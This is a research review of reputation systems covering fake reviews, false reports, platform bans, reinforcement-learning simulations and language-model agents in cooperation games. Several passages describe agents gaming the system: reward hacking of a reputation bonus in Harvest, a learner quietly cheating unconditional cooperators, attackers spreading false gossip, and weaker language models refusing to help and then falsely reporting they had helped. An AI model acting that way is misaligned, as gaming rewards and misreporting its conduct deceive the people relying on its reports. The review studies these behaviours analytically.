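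### Fake reviews

Sellers can also buy good ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in Facebook groups, usually by refunding the product's price in exchange for a five-star review. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose after the recruiting began, but the increase in ratings was short-lived.

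Sellers who buy fake reviews often advertise or change prices at the same time, so higher sales alone wouldn't prove that the reviews worked. "The Market for Fake Reviews" (He et al.) therefore uses a temporary purge in which Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Products whose sellers recruited reviewers just before the purge got little benefit from them and served as a comparison group. Products that kept their fake reviews sold considerably more.

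Once sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for young products. This suggests that sellers weren't usually buying reviews just to get good new products noticed, since real customers should then have been satisfied. Later buyers reported the poor quality, but only after others had bought the products.

### False reports

There is much less quantitative evidence on reports, because usually only the platform knows who complained and what happened next. *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) examined copyright complaints sent to Google to get links removed from its search results. Businesses targeting apparent competitors sent 57% of the complaints. These businesses had a motive to complain, but many of their complaints may have been justified, so the figure doesn't measure how many were false.

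Coordinated campaigns are easier to recognise as abuse. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds or thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Some created accounts that impersonated their targets, then reported the real accounts as fake. This is a company's description of a case it caught, with no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how often such campaigns succeed. But it does show that counting complaints is a poor way to decide whom to exclude.

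### Bans

In 2015, Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including a large one devoted to hatred of fat people and another devoted to hatred of Black people. Members kept their accounts and could still post elsewhere on the site. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared these members with similar users whose communities had stayed open.

After Reddit banned two communities, more of their users than expected stopped posting on the site. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and hate speech did not increase significantly in the communities they moved to. But Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured hate speech by counting words typical of the banned communities, so people who switched to other insults would appear to have improved. Users who came back under a new name would also be counted as having left.

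A ban can clean up a site by changing how its users behave or by driving some of them away. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, by Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), looked at two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But former members of r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. Because the study compares the same communities before and after they moved, political events at the time could explain part of the increase. The most committed members may also have been the most likely to move.

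The effect on users who stay may be smaller than the first study suggested. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed roughly 17,000 users affected by Reddit's ban of about 2,000 communities in 2020. About 16% left Reddit. The rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, by a measure of general toxicity that doesn't depend on one community's vocabulary. However, about 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic than before.

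## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can only guess at users' motives from platform records. In a simulation, they write the agents' reward and record every action, so they know each agent's goal and can compare its reputation with its behavior. They can also start with agents that have never had a reputation, which is impossible in experiments with people. But simulated agents can cheat only in ways that the simulation allows, and most of these simulations allow very few.

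The studies use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and learn at the same time, each by trial and error from its own reward.

### Where reputation enters

A learner may know nothing about reputations and only experience others helping it, refusing to help it or cutting off contact. It may also see its partner's reputation, which lets it treat well-regarded partners differently. Or its designers may reward it for having a good reputation.

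| How the learner meets reputation | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Only through how others respond | payoff |
| It also sees reputations | payoff |
| It gets a bonus for its own reputation | payoff + β × own reputation |

In the first two rows, reputation is an implicit reward, because it matters only if others act on it. The bonus in the third row is part of the objective, so a learner with a large enough β will cooperate even if nobody treats it differently. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what social feedback can do on its own.

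*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) uses reputation to set how much an agent learns from its neighbours. Agents with a low reputation rely mostly on their own experience, while those with a high reputation give more weight to information from their neighbours. This promoted cooperation without directly rewarding it.

### Why learners may never discover what a reputation is worth

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave learners a reputation system that should work in theory. Ten agents met in random pairs, and each chose whether to help the other. A central observer used stern judging to label every agent good or bad, with one error in a thousand.

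The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. The agents store the 200 encounters of each episode in memory and learn from them afterwards. For each stored encounter, the estimate for the action taken changes:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (payoff + 0.99 × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Nine times out of ten, an agent takes the action with the higher estimate. Otherwise it picks at random, to keep exploring.

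At b/c = 5, models in which agents copy their more successful peers predict 70–75% cooperation under this norm, but the Q-learners cooperated hardly more than under an ineffective norm. Even at b/c = 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

The threshold c/b explains why agents don't start learning to help. Helping increases an agent's net reward only if a good reputation raises its chance of receiving help by more than c/b, which is 0.2 when b/c is 5. Untrained agents treat good and bad partners alike, so a good reputation doesn't raise that chance at all. Helping then only reduces their reward by c, and they learn to refuse. After that, each agent helps only through random exploration, in 5% of rounds. Good and bad partners benefit equally from this help, so agents can't learn from it what a good reputation would be worth if others took it into account.

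Suppose two of an agent's nine potential partners started to help only good agents. Because they still explore, they help good agents 95% of the time and bad ones 5%. A good reputation then raises the chance of help by 0.9 × 2/9, or 0.2, and helping only breaks even. Helping becomes profitable with a third such partner, but with too few, agents that help lose by it. Anastassacos and colleagues compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best if they all hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone does worse than one who catches a hare.

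Some of the failure could be specific to this learning rule. In the description of the training, an agent's "situation" is its partner's reputation, not its own. If refusing makes an agent's next partner refuse it, the formula attributes that loss to whatever the agent does in the next round, not to the earlier refusal. But Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, also found a complete collapse with neural-network learners that could use both reputations and past moves.

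Anastassacos and colleagues had two remedies. One was to seed the population with fixed agents that always follow the norm, which supplies the missing partners. The other was an "introspective" reward:

reward = α × payoff + (1 − α) × payoff from playing against a copy of itself

An agent that always helps gets b − c against its copy, and one that always refuses gets 0. Always helping therefore gives the higher reward, whatever the others do, when α is below 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 2/3. The introspective reward removes the dilemma, since an agent that receives it has a reason to help even if nobody keeps records. Combining the two remedies stabilised cooperation, even when agents also had to learn how to assign reputations.

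Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, had more success with reputation alone. They used ten Q-learners and the same norm in a range of games, including one equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1. In that game, the agents learned to refuse when they had no reputations, but quickly learned to cooperate when they did, and needed no fixed agents to do so.

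Orzan and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller gap between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual refusal. That is hard to reconcile with the threshold, because a good reputation has to benefit its owner more at b/c = 3 than at 5 or 10. A more likely explanation is that their pairs stayed together for 200 rounds. An agent that refused would meet the same partner again in the next round, and that partner could refuse in return. This is direct reciprocity, which doesn't require third parties to respond to an agent's record.

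The success was also fragile. In further tests with neural-network learners, each agent got only a noisy reading of how much a contribution was worth. Without reputations, cooperation in the same game fell from 78% to 16%, and adding reputations raised it only to 33%. When 90% of the agents were fixed norm-followers, cooperation was 98%, though this average seems to include the fixed agents. It was also 98% in a game where helping only moved money from one agent to another and produced no gain, because the norm rewarded helping there too.

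### Punishment and exclusion

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether punishment and partner choice could do what reputation couldn't. Five learning agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds at a time. Depending on the version, they chose partners by reputation or were paired at random, and could fine their partner, a member of another pair, or both. Cooperating added 1 to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracted 1. Fining a defector added 2, and fining a cooperator subtracted 3.

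Each fine took 3 from its target and 10 from the punisher, who received a payment if the target was a defector. With a payment of 7, punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3. The agents learned not to punish, and every version ended in defection. With a payment of 12, punishing a defector earned a net 2, and cooperation emerged in every version. A better reputation and the partners it could attract evidently did not make up for a loss of 3, so the second-order free-rider problem remained until punishing defectors brought a net gain.

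Agents that could fine both partners and outsiders cooperated most but earned least, because they kept fining cooperators. Agents that could fine only their partner cooperated slightly less and earned most. As in the experiments with people, a group's level of cooperation is a poor guide to how well off it is.

All reputations in this game were public, complete and honest by assumption, so agents couldn't lie about each other. But an agent that defects and then fines a defecting partner gains 1 point (−1 + 2), the same as an agent that cooperates and fines nobody. A learner choosing partners by reputation alone couldn't tell them apart.

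In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learned which sanctions were just from what others punished, instead of having the environment decide. Every agent could see every sanction. Each agent had a classifier that learned to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish in accord with the group. Social norms emerged in populations of these agents.

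Public sanctions make enforcement easier to learn, but the classifier learns whatever others punish, even if it doesn't deserve punishment. In a population that fines its cooperators, as players in some cities did, it would presumably learn to label cooperation as punishable. A few colluding agents could try to teach everyone else a norm that suits them by sanctioning often enough.

Exclusion might seem easier to get started, because an agent can cut a tie without paying a fine. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two agents. Each agent got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and its victim got −1. In some versions, either agent could break the connection before a round, and both then got 0. The agents received no bonus or reputation score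 beyond these payoffs, so the only social feedback was the partner's response.

Two agents that both learned from scratch never established cooperation, however often they could disconnect. The results were different when the researchers fixed one agent's behaviour:

| Fixed behaviour of one agent | What happened |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates, no chance to disconnect | Cooperation collapsed as the other agent exploited it |
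| Always cooperates, can disconnect every round | Cooperation fell about halfway through training, then recovered |
| Copies the other's last move (tit for tat) | Mutual cooperation in most runs, even without disconnection |
| Always disconnects from defectors, but learns whether to cooperate | No mutual cooperation |

In the second row, the unconditional cooperator learned ostracism by itself. By the end of training, it tried to connect in 63% of rounds after the other agent cooperated and in 40% after the other agent defected. With half as many chances to disconnect, it didn't learn to discriminate (33% and 29%), and cooperation collapsed. Disconnecting at random was worse than having no choice, because the agents then met in only a quarter of rounds.

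So ostracism followed cooperation and then protected it. It couldn't come first because an agent that shuns defectors but defects itself has nothing to withhold. As the last row of the table shows, its partner gets 0 with or without the connection.

The result can't show that ostracism resists gaming. The two agents always see each other's last move, so they have no record to falsify and no third party to deceive.

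### Paying agents for their reputation

A bonus for reputation avoids the problem of getting started, because the learner doesn't have to wait for others to notice its record. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used one in Clean Up, a simple video game. Five players collect apples worth one point each. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and a player has to leave the orchard to clean it. The learners' reward was

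apples − α × (shortfall below the group's average contribution) − β × (excess above it)

where contribution means the amount of pollution cleaned, α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β was between 0.16 and 0.20. With values in the middle of these ranges, an agent that has cleaned 6 units when the average is 10 loses 10.8, and one that has cleaned 14 loses 0.72. Lagging behind is fifteen times as bad as doing too much.

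McKee and colleagues compared 120 trained agents with 120 people. When players could recognise each other and follow each other's contributions, both the agents and the people cleaned the river more, earned more and took turns cleaning. When players were anonymous, they cleaned less and relied more on separate territories. The rise in contributions is much less surprising for the agents than for the people, since the agents' reward formula penalised them heavily for contributing less than others. The people had no such formula, so the match is good evidence that the model captures something about human groups.

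The penalty compares agents only with each other, so if nobody cleans anything, nobody is below average and the reputation term is zero. If contributions start out uneven, the penalty can raise the lower ones, but it doesn't require any particular amount. Agents can't fake a contribution, because the program uses the amount of pollution they actually removed.

LR2, the method in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaves the judging to the agents. Each learns privately how to assess its neighbours, and the neighbours' average assessment, between −1 and 1, scales an agent's reward:

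reward = payoff × (β + (1 − β) × own reputation)

With β at 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 gets its full payoff, one at 0 gets half, and one at −1 gets nothing, whatever it does. LR2 stabilised and increased cooperation among agents that play with the same neighbours throughout. But the formula scales losses as well as gains. When an agent helps and gets nothing in return, its loss counts fully if its reputation is 1 but only half if its reputation is 0. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a rival team, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), argue that the larger losses discourage well-regarded agents from helping first, though they acknowledge that the formula increases these agents' gains too.

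LR2's assessments can be gamed in a subtler way. Agents learn to assess others in ways that increase their own payoff, so their assessments serve to change a neighbour's behaviour and may not describe it accurately.

### How far gossip should travel

The newest of these methods separates the parts of a reputation system so that researchers can vary one of them. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, used three steps:

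1. Assessment: an agent that sees another do something good or bad, according to fixed rules, moves its private opinion towards 1 or −1.
2. Diffusion: it averages its opinions with those of all agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius. A radius of zero keeps opinions private, and an infinite one shares them with everybody.
3. Aggregation: the program averages everyone's opinions of an agent, then averages the most recent of these results to get the agent's reputation.

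The reward is the payoff plus the reputation, with β set to 1. Agents can also see their opinions of the others around them.

In the first game, 15 agents sat at random tables of five and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone at their table. Observers approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection only if they had cooperated themselves. Agents learned to defect without the reputation system but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it, whether gossip reached some or all agents.

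The bonus is large enough to explain this without gossip. The table adds the payoff from each kind of conduct to the reputation it eventually brings.

| | Everyone else cooperates | Everyone else defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Always defects** | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Without the bonus, defecting earns 1 more in either column, but with it, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting, and more if anyone else cooperates. The baseline had neither the bonus nor the information about others, and β stayed fixed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the information. A version in which agents saw reputations but got no bonus would have shown whether they could reach cooperation in the stag hunt.

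In Harvest, the second and harder game, ten agents collect apples that grow back only where other apples remain. Agents can also shoot each other with a beam that temporarily removes the target. Observers disapprove of eating one of the last two apples in view, approve of standing next to such an apple and leaving it, and disapprove of shooting anyone whose reputation isn't negative. An observer that sees no apples disapproves of everyone nearby.

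Agents without reputations collected about 67 apples each at their best, then about 50 once they had learned to strip the orchard. In all three versions with reputations, agents ended above 110 apples each. When gossip travelled further, agents collected more apples and continued collecting until later in the episode. They also aimed the beam more accurately at agents with bad reputations. But sharing opinions with everyone lowered equality, possibly because the whole population targeted agents with bad reputations, who then had little chance to recover. Gossip within a radius of five squares kept most of the gains without lowering equality.

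Even the "private" version is only partly private. The radius limits what agents know about others, but the reputation in the reward always averages the opinions of the whole population, which somebody would have to collect in a real network.

An agent can hack a reputation bonus like any other reward, and Harvest offers obvious ways to do it. The agent could stand beside a scarce apple to collect approval, or earn a good reputation and then stay out of sight, because a reputation doesn't change while nobody is watching. The incentive is substantial because the bonus arrives at every step. Episodes last more than 480 steps, so a perfect reputation would bring over four times the reward from 110 apples.

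The agents can't have spent all their time on such tricks, because the harvest, which Wu and Silva counted separately from the bonus, more than doubled. But they could still have spent some time on them. To measure how much, researchers would have to check whether agents with rising reputations left more apples to regrow or only spent more time being seen near them. The agents couldn't falsely praise or slander each other, because they always reported their opinions truthfully.

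### Learning how to judge

Song and colleagues dropped both the bonus and the fixed rules of judgement. In their method, COOPER, an agent's only external reward is its payoff from the game, and the agent has to learn both what a reputation means and how to act on it. Each agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1 of every other agent and has three trainable parts. The first combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network. The second chooses an action based on its opinion of the partner. The third updates that opinion after the meeting, using the last two encounters with the same partner.

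An agent earns nothing from an opinion until it acts on that opinion, so the link between a good judgement and its payoff is weak. COOPER strengthens this link during training by giving the decision-making part the opinion formed after a meeting, rather than the earlier opinion that agents act on in play. The payoff can then adjust all three parts at once. Training also encourages exploration. When a learner joins agents with established rules, it also encourages the learner to agree with its neighbours.

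One experiment placed a single COOPER agent among nine fixed agents that help only those with a reputation above 0.5. On their own, such agents never start cooperating. The COOPER agent learned to help others until its reputation passed the threshold. Its good opinion of the fixed agents that helped it in return then spread by gossip, until they began to help each other. The COOPER agent could learn to help because every partner already rewarded a good reputation.

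Self-play, in which all the agents learn from scratch, is the harder test. Ten agents played a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3 (c/b = 0.6). In their network, a few agents had many neighbours and many had few.

| Version of the self-play experiment | Share of cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| Ten agents, all opinions start at 0 | 73% |
| All opinions start at −1 | 56% |
| Opinions start at random | 48% |
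| All opinions start at 1 | 38% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| Ten agents that can misreport their opinions | 47% |

COOPER did better than both LR2 and PPO, a standard learning algorithm that treated reputations as just another input. For one comparison, Song and colleagues lowered c to 0.1 because LR2 did poorly on harder dilemmas, but agents trained with PPO still ended up defecting. In the coin game, where agents move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the improvement was only moderate.

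Removing gossip reduced cooperation significantly, and removing learning from direct experience eliminated it. Each pair met about five times per episode and remembered its last two encounters, so an agent could repay a partner directly. That makes the task easier than the one Anastassacos and colleagues set, and COOPER's result doesn't clearly show that help from third parties can emerge from scratch.

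The norm that emerged when every agent could gossip with every other was also odd. Agents lowered their opinion of a partner after helping it and raised it after refusing. Two such agents alternate between both helping and both refusing, so they average 0.1 per round, half of what they would get by always helping.

Song and colleagues describe this policy as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour, but their worked example doesn't support this. An agent that refuses in a round meant for helping gets 0.5, then loses 0.3 by helping alone in the next, for the same total of 0.2 as if it had kept to the pattern. Under the rule as written, an agent's next choice depends on what it did itself, so a partner that always refused would still receive help every second round and average 0.25 a round. Gossip and further learning might punish such a partner in the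 full simulation, but under the rule alone an agent gains by cheating. A high rate of cooperation therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents have learned to reward good conduct.

### Lies, collusion and new names

Of these studies, only COOPER tests lying directly. When agents could manipulate the opinions they passed on, cooperation fell from 73% to 47%. Song and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and it measured the harm to the group rather than what the liars gained. They suggest training agents to recognise false gossip, or having each agent keep a trust score for every neighbour based on whether that neighbour's past gossip was accurate.

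Another COOPER experiment comes closer to showing an agent game the system by its own choice. The learner joined a mixed group that included two agents that helped everyone regardless of reputation. It learned that it could cheat these two without losing much, so it helped them slightly less than it helped the agents that checked reputations. It didn't refuse them completely, because word of that would have damaged its reputation with the others.

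None of these studies let an agent open a second account, as in a Sybil attack, or return under a new name, known as whitewashing, so the results can't show resistance to either. Each study had a fixed population, and every agent kept the same identity for as long as its record lasted. In Wu and Silva's system, a newcomer starts with a reputation of 0. If an agent at −1 could restart without penalty, it would immediately gain one point of reward per step without having to leave any apples on the tree.

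## Experiments with language-model agents in cooperation games

The learners in those simulations had to discover by trial and error what a reputation was worth, and many never did. A language model's training text describes tit for tat, gossip and customer reviews, so it can anticipate the consequences of a bad reputation in the first round. But in the experiments below the models' weights stay fixed, so a bad reputation can affect a model only through the text of its prompts.

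Three recent experiments gave language-model agents a reputation system, and their results look contradictory. In RepuNet, cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma was 93% with the system and 9% without it. In a study of public gossip, some models went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. In the CoopEval benchmark, reputation produced less than a third of the possible gains from cooperation.

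### RepuNet

Ren and colleagues ran RepuNet with 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini. The prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. The agents started with no connections.

After each encounter, the agent judges its partner's trustworthiness, "pro-sociality" and competence, as prompted. It gives a numerical score by dividing a weight of 1 among five levels, from very bad to very good. It also decides whether to keep the partner and whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom. The listener rates the gossip's credibility based on the gossiper's reputation and the amount of earlier gossip the listener found hard to believe.

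The agents played three games. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector, whose partner got 0. In the second, modelled on the Californian electricity experiment, agents talked in pairs and decided every five rounds whether to join an energy-saving programme. The third was an investment game in which a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could then keep or break the agreement.

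Ren and colleagues also removed parts of the system. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, across five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These differences are too large for the personas to explain. When overall cooperation was 93%, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, even if the altruistic ones always did. When it was 9%, the altruistic agents can't have cooperated more than 18% of the time. Two other models gave similar results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen3 plus agents cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet and 10% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents cooperated 95% of the time with it and 25% without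 it.

It's less clear that reputation among third parties caused the improvement. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points. Without gossip, agents judge each other only by their own encounters, which is mostly direct reciprocity. Gossip may have added little because it contained few warnings; in the energy game, about 90% of it was positive.

The agents without reputations also had a memory of past interactions but cooperated much less, so writing an assessment of a partner's behavior made a large difference beyond remembering it. The assessments may help agents pick better partners. The prompt may also have an effect of its own, because it presents helping and cooperating as something to value and has each agent rate itself on this after every encounter. Such reminders could make an agent more cooperative even if nobody treated it differently. Ren and colleagues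 didn't test a version with the same prompts but no social consequences, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Public gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues removed the altruistic personas and told every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In their system, ALIGN, agents play the donation game from the paper's theoretical analysis. They are paired at random and never meet the same partner twice. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and the recipient then posts a message about it for everyone to read.

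Recipients write these messages in their own words and choose among five graded tones, including praise, neutral comment and criticism. They don't have to tell the truth. Donors can consult the log of all messages, their own memories and their reflections on how to do better.

The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no known end. All agents in a run used the same model. Zhu and colleagues call the first four models chat models and the last four reasoning models.

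| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

All eight models cooperated more with gossip. The numbers for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are imprecise because their results varied widely over the five runs.

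Since no pair met twice, agents couldn't repay each other directly. This makes the experiment much better evidence for indirect reciprocity than RepuNet. It's also good evidence of foresight. In the runs with DeepSeek's thinking mode, no agent refused to help, so none can have learned from being punished. They must have expected that refusing would hurt them later. In their written reflections, cooperative agents mentioned reputation and long-term payoffs, while uncooperative ones focused on the immediate loss from helping.

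The runs were also short. Judging by the image scores that Zhu and colleagues report, each agent was a donor only four times. The agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would still cooperate after a hundred rounds of mistakes and quarrels.

With gossip, the chat models helped 87% of the time on average and the reasoning models 85%. The two groups differed more when helping wasn't in an agent's interest. If agents knew which round was the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, as theory predicts, while some chat models still helped at high rates. Reasoning models also responded more strongly to how much future payoffs counted. They were more likely to criticise a donor that refused, whereas chat models mostly commented neutrally.

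When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Even then, several models did worse than with written messages. A bare number evidently gives a language model less information than a sentence explaining what the donor did and what the recipient thought of it.

In one of the tests that allowed gaming, two attackers never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised everybody else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped helping the attackers. But the test had only two attackers, and a Sybil attacker could create far more identities.

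In another test, donors could post reports about their own conduct. The strongest reasoning models mostly helped and reported honestly. Weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their own long-term payoffs. The test doesn't show what a model would do if lying were profitable.

### CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran with and without reasoning and counted as two models. They prompted each of the six to maximise its own points.

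The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0.
- **Public goods game:** Three players share a pool that multiplies contributions by 1.5.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2. Each player therefore wants to go just below the other, until both name 2.
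- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

In the reputation version, agents got new random partners every round and could see what those partners had done in the last three rounds. A version with higher-order information also showed the records of the agents those partners had met. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round.

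In the repetition version, the same players met every round. In the mediation version, agents could delegate their decision to a mediator, which chose an action based on how many players had delegated. For example, it might cooperate only if everyone delegated. Under contracts, agents paid each other depending on what they did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives their overall scores. The other columns show the paper's average payoffs for each game, converted to the same scale.

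| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, first-order information | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, higher-order information | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
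| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation helped considerably in the trust game and not at all in the Traveler's Dilemma. Higher-order information, which should help in theory, led to lower scores in every game. The difference is clear in the public goods and trust games, but could be chance in the other two. The prompt format may be the cause, since it showed each partner's history as a branching list with the histories of earlier partners nested inside it.

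#### What the theorem promises

Reputation can work in these games, so these results must have another cause. Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium, then under each mechanism the players can get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its behaviour at any point, even after somebody has cheated, so threats of punishment are credible. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round also has to be high enough.

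The proof for reputation relies on the standing rule and requires higher-order information and an unlimited history, whereas the experiments showed agents only three rounds. For shorter histories, and for first-order information, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if the history is long enough, and agents may have no reason to carry out the punishments it depends on. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

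Three rounds of punishment would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator adds 1 to an agent's payoff. If later partners respond by defecting for three rounds, the cheater loses 1 in each round that takes place. The probabilities that these rounds take place are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, so the expected loss is 1.95.

The same calculation gives a gain of 1 and a loss of 5.9 in the Traveler's Dilemma, and a gain of 10 and a loss of 11.7 for the partner in the trust game. The size of the incentive can't explain the results, because reputation failed where cheating would be least profitable and worked best where the margin was smallest. It may have helped in the trust game that an investor has no reason to hold back if it expects its partner to share.

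#### What the models did with a record

The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

That gives agents little incentive to build up a record. But the models may not have been penalizing partners for cooperating. Partners without a history exist only in the first round, so the same result would appear if the models simply became less cooperative over time. The models' explanations of their choices in the reputation games mentioned uncertainty about other players 58% of the time and hardly ever mentioned reciprocity.

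A decline over time might also explain why, with first-order information in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. The fall is odd because a longer future should make a reputation more valuable, and Zhu and colleagues found that a longer future did increase cooperation.

But Tewolde and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds instead of ending games at random, and gave later rounds less weight according to how likely they were to take place. With 15 rounds, the first accounts for about 30% of the score when the chance of another round is 70%, and about 13% when it is 90%. So if agents cooperate at first and then stop, the score would fall as the chance rises, even if they behaved the same way in both cases.

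#### Selection was not tested for reputation

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users switch to the models that earn most. Switching lowered the overall score from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, but raised it to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. Models that earned little because they cheated or were too trusting lost users to models that cooperated reliably.

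They summarise this by saying that selection makes the mechanisms more effective, but they couldn't run the simulation for reputation. The simulation requires each model's results against every other model, and partners change every round in the reputation games. It is therefore still unknown whether selection would favour cooperators or cheats in a reputation system.

### Why RepuNet and CoopEval may disagree

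In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents cooperated 93% of the time with RepuNet. CoopEval's score of 0.41 for first-order reputation means agents cooperated about 41% of the time, because each act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total payoff. The two designs differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

| | RepuNet | ALIGN | CoopEval's reputation games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners** | Agents can keep or drop them | Random, and no pair meets twice | Random every round |
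| **Instructions** | Half selfish, half altruistic personas | Maximise own long-term payoff | Maximise own points |
| **Models in one game** | One | One | Several |
| **Information about others** | Written judgements and scores | Written judgements | Lists of past actions |

Partner choice could explain why the results of RepuNet and CoopEval differ. Agents in RepuNet can leave a defector and stay with a cooperator, while agents in CoopEval have to play whoever they are paired with next. Theory and experiments with people both suggest that choosing partners makes cooperation much easier.

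The ablations don't confirm this hypothesis. Ren and colleagues didn't test RepuNet with reputations and random partners, so we don't know how much of its success depends on partner choice. Without RepuNet, their agents could still form connections, but cooperation collapsed, so being able to choose partners isn't enough by itself. It isn't necessary either, since ALIGN's agents couldn't choose partners and most models still cooperated over 90% of the time.

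RepuNet and CoopEval disagree less if RepuNet is compared with CoopEval's repeated games instead of its reputation games. The repeated games are the closer match to RepuNet without gossip, which worked almost as well even though agents knew only about partners they had met themselves. Repetition reached 77% cooperation in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. The remaining difference from RepuNet's 90% is small enough that the altruistic personas or the prompts could easily explain it.

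This still doesn't explain why ALIGN and CoopEval had different results, since both tested indirect reciprocity among self-interested agents with random partners. Written judgements may be the reason. Agents that read a message criticising a donor learn that the donor's conduct was unacceptable, while agents that see only a list of actions have to judge the conduct themselves. Cooperation fell when Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with numbers, which supports this explanation.

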